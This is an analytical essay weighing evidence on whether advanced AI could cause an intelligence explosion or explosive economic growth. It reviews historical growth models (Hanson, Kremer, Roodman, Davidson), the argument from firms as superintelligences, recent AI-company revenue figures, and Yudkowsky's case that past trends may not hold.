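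In their September 2025 answer, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor said that the reply mostly did not address their argument. They do not think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because many obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system, where a better design cannot remove them. For example, an AI might still need real-world data, or trials on people that society will not allow it to rush. The AI Futures Project had already argued that such limits depend on how much a system learns from each example. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars do not inherently need decades of development.

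Two months later, both sides signed a statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do virtually everything that top humans can do, faster and more cheaply, and that the normal-technology view would have failed if companies developed and deployed such a system within a decade. The three AI Futures Project signatories gave median dates for such a system between 2030 and 2035, though the group has since moved its forecasts earlier. In the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least 50 years.

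Both sides expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, so high scores do not help decide between them. Automated research would be a better test. Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### What the productivity figures can show

US output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 but by only 1.6% a year after that, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025). The later average would barely reflect a recent acceleration. If growth had been 1.6% for 18 years and then 3% for one year, the average would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points.

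Baily and Kane (June 2026) still considered generative AI's effect on productivity uncertain. Many innovations raise productivity growth only until everyone has them. Baily and Kane found suggestive evidence that generative AI belongs to two kinds with longer-lasting effects: technologies that keep improving and inspire further inventions, and technologies that make research more efficient. They therefore expect faster productivity growth, but do not treat it as having already happened.

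Economists' forecasts for the coming decade vary widely, but none of their main estimates is close to explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a response by Aghion and Bunel that puts the gain at 0.7 points. The larger gain is about the size of the drop in US productivity growth since 2007, so it would only bring growth back to roughly the postwar rate.

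GDP could miss much of the AI sector's growth. Suppose an AI company does ten times as much work for its customers as it did a year ago, for the same total revenue. Its real output has grown tenfold, but GDP will reflect this only if statisticians record a 90% fall in the price of each piece of work, which requires comparing two models that may differ greatly in what they can do. Research that a company does for its own use is even harder to measure. National accounts generally value it at cost, so if an AI doubled a laboratory's discoveries on the same budget, measured output would not rise until the discoveries led to something people could buy.

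Even with better price data, rapid AI progress might not show up as explosive GDP growth, because a sector's growth counts toward GDP roughly in proportion to spending on it. If a sector with 1% of spending doubled its output in a year, it would add about one percentage point to GDP growth. That is a lot compared with 2%, but only a hundredth of the sector's own growth. Weak links make this gap persist, because spending shifts toward whatever remains scarce. Ordinary GDP growth is therefore better evidence about the economy as a whole than about how fast AI is improving.

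### What the 150-year window leaves out

The 2% record begins after the Industrial Revolution, so it leaves out every earlier acceleration in world growth. A forecaster in 1700 who looked only at the previous 150 years would have seen no sign of industrial growth. The forecast depends largely on how far back the data go, and steady growth since 1870 does not show that 1870 is the right place to start.

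Even within the window, the record is too short to make another acceleration very unlikely. The growth rate did not change lastingly in any of its roughly 15 decades. Laplace's rule therefore gives a probability of 1 in 17, or about 6%, that the next decade will bring such a change, and about 24% over the next five decades. These figures ignore everything specific to AI and count lasting slowdowns as well as accelerations, so they are only a rough starting point. But a forecaster who began at 6% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16 to reach even odds, which is achievable.

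*AI is Not Normal Technology* (oliviahelens, 2026) raises a narrower objection, that gradual effects at first would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Electricity and computers took over some tasks and left people to do the rest, including most of the research. Jones himself gives this as the reason growth stayed near 2%. The historical record is a good guide to AI for as long as the tasks left to people limit growth, but it includes no technology that took over those tasks too.

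## The case that long-run growth points to another acceleration

The steady growth since 1870 looks less typical in a longer record. Annual growth in world output first exceeded 0.03% around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the next about five hundred. If the intervals had kept shrinking at that pace, growth would have reached 30% a year by about 1950. It did not, so anyone who forecasts from this record has to explain why growth sped up for so long and why it then leveled off.

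One approach is to divide history into a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them, and to estimate when the next jump is due. Another is to fit a single curve in which the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger, and to treat the past century as an interruption of that trend.

### Hunting, farming and industry

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides two million years of economic history into growth modes, long periods in which output grows at a roughly constant rate. No one measured world output before modern times, so Hanson used a series that the economist Brad De Long had estimated from population figures by assuming that most people in the distant past lived near subsistence. Hanson replaced the estimates for before 10,000 BC with newer ones, giving him 54 data points in total.

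He began by adding several exponential curves, each with its own starting size and doubling time. The slow curves make up most of the total at first, and the fast ones overtake them later. He chose the sizes and doubling times that minimized the squared gaps between the logarithms of the total and the data, so that a 10% error counts equally in every era. Four curves gave an average error of 1.8%, but one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, seemed only to smooth the switch from farming to industry.

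His preferred version lets each switch be sharp or gradual. It combines an old mode and a new one like this:

output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

If a = 1, this is a plain sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and a value close to zero makes it very gradual. Three curves were now enough, with an average error of 1.7%. Farming competed with hunting for land and labor, and the a for farming was 2.4. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and industrial methods spread to farms. The a for industry was only 0.09.

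| Growth mode | When it began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | 144 times |

The top row shows the growth of the largest animal brains, which Hanson included for comparison although it is not economic output. If the next mode speeds up growth by about as much as earlier ones did, its doubling time will be 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) divided by one of the factors in the last column. Dividing by 144 gives 2.3 weeks, and dividing by 246 gives 1.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year (2^26).

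Hanson called the agreement between these figures remarkable, but it depends on which version of the model he used. In the version that sums four curves, the industrial economy doubles every 15 years and the earlier speed-ups are less alike, so the same reasoning gives a next doubling time of anywhere from three weeks to four years.

The 6.3-year doubling time is also a projection. It applies once industry has fully taken over, and the model puts the halfway point of that takeover in 2020. Growth at that point should be midway between the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.7% a year, but the world economy grew by 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. De Long's figures add about 0.7 percentage points a year since 1800 for better and more varied goods, which explains only part of the gap.

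The date of the next mode is even less certain. If industry had lasted only as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting doublings in other ways gives dates between 2067 and 2120. Hanson also refitted the model using only data up to 1900. It gave nearly the same industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, but put the halfway point at about 2060, so it projected 22-fold growth in the twentieth century, when output grew 37-fold. He concluded that the model was better at estimating growth rates than dates.

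### How a new mode would arrive

Hanson simulated a transition to a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, with the transition as gradual as the switch to industry. The new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% in 2040. Its first noticeable effect comes in 2041, when it raises the rate by 6%, for example from 3% to about 3.2%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. If growth comes in jumps like this, GDP figures will give almost no warning of a takeoff.

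Other figures might give more warning. Hanson suggested that a faster mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. It would then grow at its own rate inside the old economy, long before it was big enough to affect the total. The number of scientific journals, for instance, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double. Forecasters could look for a small sector already growing at the speed of the next mode. Hanson's candidate was computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years. That is far faster than the economy but far slower than the two-week doubling time projected for the next mode.

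Hanson can expect this acceleration and still reject a local takeoff, because the two-week doubling time is for the whole world economy. In his account, a fast-growing sector usually slows when it reaches the limits of the economy around it. It becomes a new growth mode only if it changes the rest of the economy so much that total growth speeds up to match. This fits his argument that every project depends on progress made elsewhere. But the model contains no firms or countries, and it would work equally well if one company owned the entire new sector. It is therefore compatible with his case against local takeoff but does not strengthen it. Rapid growth also makes delays matter more. With a two-week doubling time, a competitor eight weeks behind the leader would be a sixteenth of its size.

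### More people, more ideas

Hanson's model describes the jumps but explains little about their causes. The usual explanation for accelerating growth starts with the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. If a country doubles its factories and workers, it can make twice as much with the know-how it already has. If it also doubles its know-how, output more than doubles.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used this to explain the growth of world population. In the simplest version of his argument, everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. For most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer, and the extra people had more ideas. The population's growth rate therefore rises in proportion to its size. This is the hyperbolic growth described earlier, with B equal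 to 1.

Von Foerster and his colleagues made a related point in 1960. If the populations of two isolated islands each grow by 1% a year, their combined population also grows by 1%, so exponential growth (B = 0) requires no interaction between people. Once people copy one another's inventions, the size of the connected population affects the growth rate.

Kremer fitted his equation to population estimates going back a million years. Using data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. He also compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by initial population exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. But Davidson points out that Eurasia may also have had better plants and animals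 to domesticate than Australia, and five regions are too few to separate the two explanations.

### The doomsday that passed

Von Foerster's formula had the world's population reaching infinity on 13 November 2026. The population was doubling about every 30 years when he published it. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under the formula it should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The exact date was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. Population is now growing far too slowly for the prediction to come true even within that margin.

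The curve failed because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer. Population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020). The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's projections stayed fairly accurate until around 1993, so the curve roughly matched the size of the population for about 25 years after growth stopped accelerating. A close fit to the level of population or output is therefore weak evidence that growth is still speeding up.

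### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman applied the same equation to world output, which kept growing quickly after population growth slowed. His preferred series, in 1990 dollars, begins in 10,000 BC with output of $1.6 billion, or four million people living on $400 a year each. It ends in 2019 with output of $73.6 trillion.

He illustrates the acceleration with an economy that has one unit each of labor, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labor, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy then adds four units of each input. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. In the following generation, each input rises to 42 and output to 1,764, a 49-fold increase.

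The model that Roodman fits to the data has a single variable, output (y), and roughly this form:

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

The term δ covers gains and losses that do not depend on the size of the economy, such as forgotten knowledge or worn-out equipment. The shocks represent events such as plagues and wars, and their effects persist because a smaller economy grows more slowly. In one batch of 20 simulated histories, one economy exploded by 3000 BC, while others had not exploded by AD 5000.

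Roodman chooses the parameter values that make the recorded history most likely. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46% (2^0.55 = 1.46). Steady exponential growth would require B to be zero, which is eleven standard errors below his estimate. Starting from output in 2019, the median simulation reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. The model gives a chance of only 1 in 10^69 that output never reaches infinity. That figure assumes that the equation is right, and the chance that it is wrong is far larger. Depending on which dates he includes, the median year ranges from 2041 to 2060.

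The 2047 date depends heavily on growth returning to trend. As a rough check, the formula given earlier, which ignores shocks and depreciation, has a curve with B at 0.55 and growth at 3% reaching infinity in 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 60 years, which is around 2080 counting from 2019. To reach infinity in 2047, the economy would already have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Davidson finds that Roodman's full model implied about 7% growth that year, roughly twice the actual rate. The model treats the shortfall as a temporary run of bad luck, although growth has been below the model's implied rate for decades.

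Davidson built a simpler model that starts from the world's actual growth rate today. Each time output rises by 60%, the model multiplies the growth rate by a ratio picked at random from past periods, with recent periods more likely to be picked. Starting from today's growth moves the median date for the first year of 30% growth from 2043 in Roodman's model to 2093 in Davidson's. Davidson's model gives a 10% chance that such a year comes by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never does.

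A hyperbolic curve would also give much more warning than Hanson's jump. With B at 0.55 and growth starting at 3%, the next doubling of output would take 19 years, and the four after that would take 13, 9, 6 and 4 years. People would see growth accelerate for decades before output was doubling every year.

### What Roodman makes of infinity

Roodman thinks the model predicts infinite output because it leaves out something that becomes important when growth is fast. For example, new technology takes time to spread, but in the equation every improvement raises output everywhere at once. Allowing for the delay removes the infinity, but he thinks output could still become "stupendously big", most plausibly because of AI.

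The model also leaves out natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He hopes this is unrealistic, partly because the model does not allow for people changing their behavior as resources run short. He takes the model's projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could surge or crash. His outside view therefore supports a wider range of futures than the record of 2% growth does, including some in which growth ends in disaster.

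### How AI could restart the loop

Davidson attributes the leveling-off to a break in Kremer's loop. Since about 1880, families in rich countries have had fewer children even though incomes have risen. Extra output has made people richer instead of increasing the population, so it no longer adds to the number of people who might have ideas. Like Jones, Davidson thinks a growing number of researchers has kept growth steady since then, even as ideas became harder to find. He expects slower population growth to slow economic growth unless there is major progress in AI.

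AI could restore the feedback loop in which more output means more workers, who produce more ideas and so more output. Davidson imagines a company selling robots that can do any job for less than a human worker costs. Firms could then increase the supply of labor by spending some of their output on more robots. In many standard growth models, this makes growth accelerate even if ideas keep getting harder to find, because the number of robot researchers rises quickly enough to compensate.

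Davidson concludes that explosive growth would not need perfect robots, but would need AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks, including production, research and putting new technology to use. He accepts that regulation, slow experiments or a few tasks, as in Jones's weak links, could still hold growth back. But he thinks it less than 50% likely that such a bottleneck would keep growth below 30% a year. The rewards for removing one would be huge, and it might be enough for one country to do so. China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for four decades, although it was catching up with richer countries, and many businesses have grown by 30% a year.

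The historical record is better evidence that such a loop accelerates growth than of how quickly the new one would do so. Before 1880, adding a worker meant raising a child. A robot factory or a data center could add workers much faster, so the values Roodman estimated from human history need not apply to an economy of machines.

### The argument from ignorance

Davidson also argues that even people who distrust all of these models should not rule out explosive growth. Growth has risen greatly over the past ten thousand years, and economists do not agree on why. Someone who does not know what caused the earlier increases cannot rule out another. To do so, they would have to reject every theory that makes explosive growth plausible.

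Growth of 30% a year is far outside anything the world has seen, but so were 0.3% growth in 1400 and 3% growth in 1900. A forecaster who ruled out unprecedented growth would have been wrong both times. Our inability to describe in detail how the economy would grow so fast is also weak evidence against it, since people in 1600 could not have described a factory economy either. Davidson is similarly cautious about Hanson's forecast, because he doubts anyone can infer the date or size of the next jump from so few past ones.

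Ignorance about future growth can justify giving another acceleration a probability above zero, but it does not determine how high that probability should be. It is also consistent with a lasting slowdown, which Davidson considers highly plausible.

### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson uses the usual threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year. His detailed estimate counts such growth only if it begins before 2100 and lasts more than ten years. He cautiously concludes that the overall probability of explosive growth is more than 10%. This combines a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a more than one-third chance that it then causes explosive growth.

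In an appendix, he gives his best guess for the probability of explosive growth as about 30%. He puts the chance that AI can do any remote job as well as a top human worker by 2080 at 45%. If that happens, he gives an 80% chance that AI tends to produce explosive growth and a 75% chance that no unexpected bottleneck prevents it, for a combined 60%. That makes 27% (0.45 × 0.6), and a small allowance for explosive growth without such AI brings it close to 30%. He also gives about a 40% chance that growth in output per person falls below 1.5% a year. He warns that on another day his figure for explosive growth might have been as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

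The economists in the largest survey he found were far more skeptical. All were at least 90% sure that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey showed them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and did not mention AI. On average, they rated their own expertise in such forecasts at 6 out of 10.

The 45% is the most dated part of Davidson's estimate. He wrote in 2021, well before the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for automated research to 2027. Raising the 45% to 90% and keeping his other figures would put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 54%.

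## The case that firms are already superintelligent and have not exploded

Davidson's forecast of explosive growth relies on a feedback loop in which machines help to make better machines. Large firms already have a loop of this kind, and some people treat their record as evidence against an intelligence explosion. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many firms outperform any individual at a wide range of cognitive tasks.
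2. These firms use their abilities to improve themselves, including their ability to solve problems.
3. No firm has undergone an intelligence explosion.
4. Therefore, superhuman ability combined with self-improvement is not enough to cause an explosion.

The conclusion leaves an AI explosion possible, but anyone who expects one has to identify something that AI has and firms lack, such as the ability to copy itself cheaply. The argument's proponents stress different steps. Sebastian Benthall mainly argues that organizations are superhuman and try to become more so, Ramez Naam stresses that none has exploded, and Katja Grace emphasizes that the usual case for an AI explosion would also apply to organizations.

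### Organizations that try to get smarter

Benthall, an information scientist, set out his view in a LessWrong post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*. He counts an organization's computers as part of it, along with its people. Bostrom uses the term "collective superintelligence" for a system that gains superhuman ability by combining many lesser minds. The AI researcher Luke Muehlhauser had told Benthall that organizations were not superintelligent, because none is better than people at everything from composing music to proving theorems. Benthall replied that only the skills relevant to an organization's goals should count.

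Organizations also try to make themselves more intelligent by hiring analysts, buying software and computing power, and funding AI research. Benthall concluded that many are already more intelligent than any human and are actively trying to improve. The further conclusion that there is little reason to worry about an intelligence explosion appears only in the post's title, and he did not explain in the post why organizations had improved so slowly.

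A later paper offers a possible reason. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from an equation of Bostrom's:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose a system devotes a fixed share of its intelligence, I, to improving itself, so that optimization power is a × I. If recalcitrance stays constant at k, intelligence grows at a rate of (a/k) × I, which is exponential growth. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, as b × I, the system gains the same amount of intelligence, a/b, each year, however intelligent it becomes.

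Recalcitrance could rise because a system makes the easiest improvements first. Benthall also argues that self-improvement runs into hard limits in prediction, which most other cognitive tasks depend on. Once a system's calculations are perfectly accurate and as fast as its hardware allows, it can improve further only by getting new hardware and better data from the outside world. Firms are in much the same position. But Benthall does not estimate how far existing systems are from these limits, and a limit far above human ability would not prevent a fast takeoff. He says the argument is not decisive.

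### Intel and its chips

Naam, a science fiction writer, made the best-known version of the argument in 2014, in guest posts on the novelist Charles Stross's blog. He argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that a great many corporations, which already have far more than human intelligence, are working to increase it, yet "not one has achieved transcendence".

His favorite example is Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors and better chip-design software. Those processors then run the software that helps design the next generation. This is the kind of loop that Good described, and it helped to drive Moore's law, the repeated doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But the time between doublings stayed roughly constant instead of getting shorter.

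Whether this counts as an explosion depends on the definition. Benthall's 2017 paper treats exponential growth as an explosion, and a quantity that doubles every two years grows about a millionfold in forty. By that standard, Intel took part in an explosion of computing power. The claim that no firm has exploded is safer if it means that no firm has improved at an ever-increasing rate. Intel's chips improved enormously, but Intel itself did not become a million times better at designing them, and it eventually lost its manufacturing lead to the Taiwanese company TSMC.

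Naam thinks the feedback loop hasn't caused an explosion because the difficulty of hard problems grows faster than their size. Chemists can buy trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. Even the fastest approximate methods need about four times as much computation when the size of the problem doubles. If designing intelligence is similar, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 40% more intelligent than itself (√2 is about 1.4). That successor could design an AI 19% more intelligent than itself, and the gains would keep shrinking. Together, they would only double the first AI's intelligence.

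This ceiling exists because each AI in the example gets the same fixed amount of time and cannot build on earlier research. Suppose instead that research accumulates, that reaching intelligence N takes a total of N² units of research, and that an AI does research at a rate equal to N. Then:

d(N²)/dt = N, so dN/dt = ½

In Benthall's model, intelligence grows without limit, but only linearly. If better AI also allowed a company to run more copies, so that the rate of research rose with the square of intelligence instead of in proportion to it, growth would be exponential. Predicting how fast intelligence would grow therefore requires an estimate of how fast research effort grows, as well as how difficult the problem is.

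Naam added that the first AI smarter than a person would still be far less capable than the tens of thousands of people whose work went into it. He thought it would be more likely to get job offers from large organizations than to take over the world. He also thought such an AI was a long way off because few people had an incentive to build one. The incentives have clearly changed since then, but they bear on when a takeoff would happen, not how fast it would be.

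Even someone who accepts all of this can expect a takeoff lasting years. The novelist William Hertling, replying to Naam, agreed that AI would not improve itself beyond human understanding in days or weeks. He imagined an AI testing 1,000 ideas for improving itself, one at a time, with 12 hours of training and checks for each, so that one round would take 1.4 years. But he thought that cheaper computing could turn a single AI into a civilization of fast-thinking copies within twenty years, even without an intelligence explosion.

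### Good's argument with companies in place of machines

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, raised the comparison in an online discussion of Bostrom's work. She argued that the case for an AI explosion seemed to apply just as well to organizations, because it did not depend on the improving entity being software.

Good's argument is easy to rewrite with companies designing ever better companies, yet hardly anyone concludes that such an explosion is coming. Grace thought this was reasonable, but she said that people who expect an explosion in AI then need to explain why the argument works for AI and fails for organizations. She did not think such explanations were hard to find. Her claim is therefore much weaker than a forecast that AI will improve slowly, because she is only asking for a missing premise.

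She also separated the question of whether an organization could quickly become far more intelligent from whether its rivals would keep up. The record of individual firms is clearer evidence on the second question. No firm has outrun everyone else, as Hanson's UberTool planned to do. But if firms improve mainly by copying and trading with one another, an explosion would show up as faster growth across the whole economy. World growth did speed up while modern firms were spreading, at least until the twentieth century, so firms may have taken part in a slow, shared acceleration even though none exploded alone.

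### Firms with bad goals

People sometimes call firms superintelligent for a different reason, to argue that firms' goals conflict with everyone else's. Benthall comes close to this argument in his post when he asks what follows if some highly intelligent organizations are "mean". The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a 2017 essay that when technology executives imagine an AI pursuing one goal at any cost, they are describing their own companies' pursuit of growth. Stross has similarly called corporations "slow AIs".

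This claim may be relevant to whether people can control powerful AI, but it has little bearing on how fast AI will improve. A company could pollute a river for a century without becoming more intelligent, and an AI could improve explosively while doing exactly what its owners wanted. Agreeing with Chiang about what companies want therefore doesn't commit someone to accepting or rejecting any premise in the argument about speed.

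### Size and lifespan

Self-improvement is more likely to run away if a system becomes more productive per unit of input as it grows. The physicist Geoffrey West and his colleagues found that cities do this. Measures such as total wages and patents rise with roughly the 1.15 power of a city's population, so a city twice as large produces about 2.2 times as much, or 11% more per person. In companies, however, profit per employee tends to fall with size. If profit rose with the 0.9 power of staff, for example, doubling the staff would multiply profit by only 1.87, so profit per employee would fall by 7%.

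This fits the idea that coordinating people uses up much of what large organizations gain from size. But comparing large firms with small ones only shows what tends to accompany more staff, not what would happen if a firm of constant size kept finding better ways to think. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence.

Firms also tend not to last long. West and his colleagues found that about half of publicly traded American companies disappear within roughly ten years, and that older companies are about as likely to disappear as younger ones. At that rate, about one in 32 would last fifty years and one in a thousand a century. Many disappear through mergers, so their staff and methods may live on in another company. Even so, few firms have had long to build on their own improvements.

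Firms' growth also usually slows as they get larger. Data from the investment firm ICONIQ on fast-growing software companies suggest that growth rates fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. A company growing at 100% a year would grow at 50% to 67% after its next doubling.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The leading AI companies have broken that pattern. Anthropic's revenue grew by around 800% in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it reached $16.95 billion, up 1,127% on a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Revenue had doubled more than three times in that year, and on ICONIQ's figures three doublings should have cut growth from 800% to between 100% and 240% a year.

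The closest precedent for Anthropic's growth among large companies is Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use. Nvidia's annual revenue rose nearly fivefold, from $27 billion to $130 billion, in the two fiscal years to January 2025. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in one year, although from a smaller base. By the end of October 2026, its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

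For a while, Anthropic grew faster as it got bigger, which is the pattern of hyperbolic growth. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. The second-quarter figure implies first-quarter revenue of about $4.8 billion, so growth had averaged about 85% a quarter over the two quarters before that. Revenue was doubling roughly every ten weeks in the second quarter, but every five and a half months in the third. The third-quarter rate is still equivalent to growth of about 370% a year.

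OpenAI's revenue growth slowed more abruptly. Revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, puts annualized revenue at roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's own expectations. Annualized revenue is an informal measure that can scale up revenue from a quarter, a month or even a day, so small differences between companies mean little.

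These figures are strong evidence against using older firms to set an upper limit on how fast an AI company can grow. A forecast made in 2025 from the record of software companies would have been wrong by a wide margin within a year. That error should also make forecasters less confident that past firms show a limit on how fast AI can improve.

But the figures do not show that a takeoff has begun. Revenue depends on what customers will pay and which company they choose, as well as on what the models can do. Forlini attributes OpenAI's stall partly to a poor reception for its latest model and describes strong competition for business customers. Price cuts can also hide growth in use. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

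Anthropic's costs are more informative. Its operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion between those quarters. The increase was about 46%, almost the same as the increase in revenue, after excluding $2 billion in charges for an employee donation program, which are not a cost of running models. A company exploding through self-improvement should get more and more out of each dollar it spends. Anthropic was mostly buying more computing power to serve more customers, and it depended on the rest of the economy to supply that power.

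If Anthropic's revenue kept growing twelvefold a year from $81 billion, it would pass current world output, about $111 trillion, in less than three years. Either its growth will slow dramatically or the world economy will explode, and we can't tell which from the revenue curve. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is currently about 0.1% of world output.

### How much the absence of exploding firms should count

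Bayes' rule can show how far the record of firms should lower someone's estimate of the probability that an AI able to outperform people and improve itself will explode. If such an AI would not explode, it is no surprise that no firm has, so the size of the reduction depends on how surprising the record would be if the AI would explode. It would be surprising only if the AI would explode for a reason that also applies to firms.

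Let c be the probability that the reason applies to firms, assuming that the claim about AI is true. If the reason applies to firms, some firm would almost certainly have exploded by now. The probability of seeing no exploding firms is then about 1 − c if the claim is true and about 1 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 − c.

| Chance that the reason would also apply to firms (c) | Likelihood ratio | An estimate of 50% becomes | An estimate of 10% becomes |
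|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 44% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 33% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 9% | 1% |

The record of firms is strong evidence against Good's original argument, which implies that superior problem-solving ability is enough for an explosion. Someone who accepts that premise should choose a high value of c and lower their estimate a great deal. The evidence is weak against versions of the argument that rely on copying or speed, since these are features of software that firms lack. A low value of c is appropriate for those versions, and the estimate will barely change.

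The number of firms hardly affects the strength of this argument. If each of 1,000 firms had an independent 1% chance of exploding, the chance that none did would already be about 1 in 23,000, and adding more firms would not make firms any more comparable to AI. All firms consist of people, so they may all have failed to explode for the same reason. It would therefore be a mistake to apply Laplace's rule to a thousand firms and conclude that AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exploding.

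Forecasters also risk counting the same evidence twice. Everyone who has estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion knew that companies had not had one, so many estimates already take this into account. The record of firms also overlaps with that of economic growth, because firms produce much of the world's output. A forecaster who has lowered an estimate because the US economy has grown steadily since 1870 should not make another full reduction because American companies had no intelligence explosion in the same period.

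## The case that no past event is a close enough comparison

All the forecasts so far extend a past record, whether of world output, American incomes or firms, to a world with advanced AI. Yudkowsky thinks this is a mistake, because a trend is a good guide only while its causes stay the same. Human brains of much the same size and speed did the research behind every technology on record, and an AI that did its own research would change that.

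### Moore's law with faster engineers

Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart that extended the historical trend of Moore's law until a $1,000 computer was as powerful as a human brain, then a thousand times as powerful, then a billion times. Yudkowsky asked why the trend would stay the same once such powerful minds existed. Kurzweil replied that those minds were what would keep it going. He was answering on the spot and may have changed his view since, but his answer treats the doubling time as fixed and expects everything else to fit it.

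Yudkowsky thinks the doubling time for chips depends on how fast engineers solve the new problems in each generation, so faster engineers should shorten it. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He concludes that a mind could in principle run a million times as fast as ours, doing a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He finds it hard to believe that engineers that fast would still need 18 months for the next generation of chips.

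In a crude version of the calculation, the researchers run on the chips they design. The first doubling of speed takes 18 months. The researchers are then twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. In symbols, let x be the amount of time the researchers have experienced, and suppose that computer speed is e^x. Then:

dx/dt = e^x, so speed = 1/(c − t)

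Here t is calendar time and c is the date when the curve reaches infinity. This is hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1, as in Kremer's simplest model of population. Yudkowsky does not believe the dates, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. He concludes only that progress should speed up. The old doubling time would continue only if chip design became much harder just as AI took it over.

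Naam's example of Intel seems to count against this, since computers have helped to design chips for decades without shortening the doubling time, but people still did the slow part of the work. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky guessed that giving researchers computers a thousand times as fast would speed up AI progress by at most a factor of five, and that making the researchers themselves a thousand times as fast might speed it up fiftyfold. Even the second guess implies that delays such as waiting for experiments would cancel 95% of the gain.

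Economists have a similar argument, the Lucas critique. They had observed a trade-off between unemployment and inflation, called the Phillips curve, while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Federal Reserve stopped trying to moderate inflation so that it could push unemployment lower, employers and workers began to expect inflation, and the trade-off shifted. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that forecasts of a new policy's effects should start from things the policy does not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

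Von Foerster's population curve failed for the same kind of reason once richer families began having fewer children, but that change slowed growth. A change in causes is a reason to distrust a trend, but further argument is needed to show whether growth will be faster or slower than the trend.

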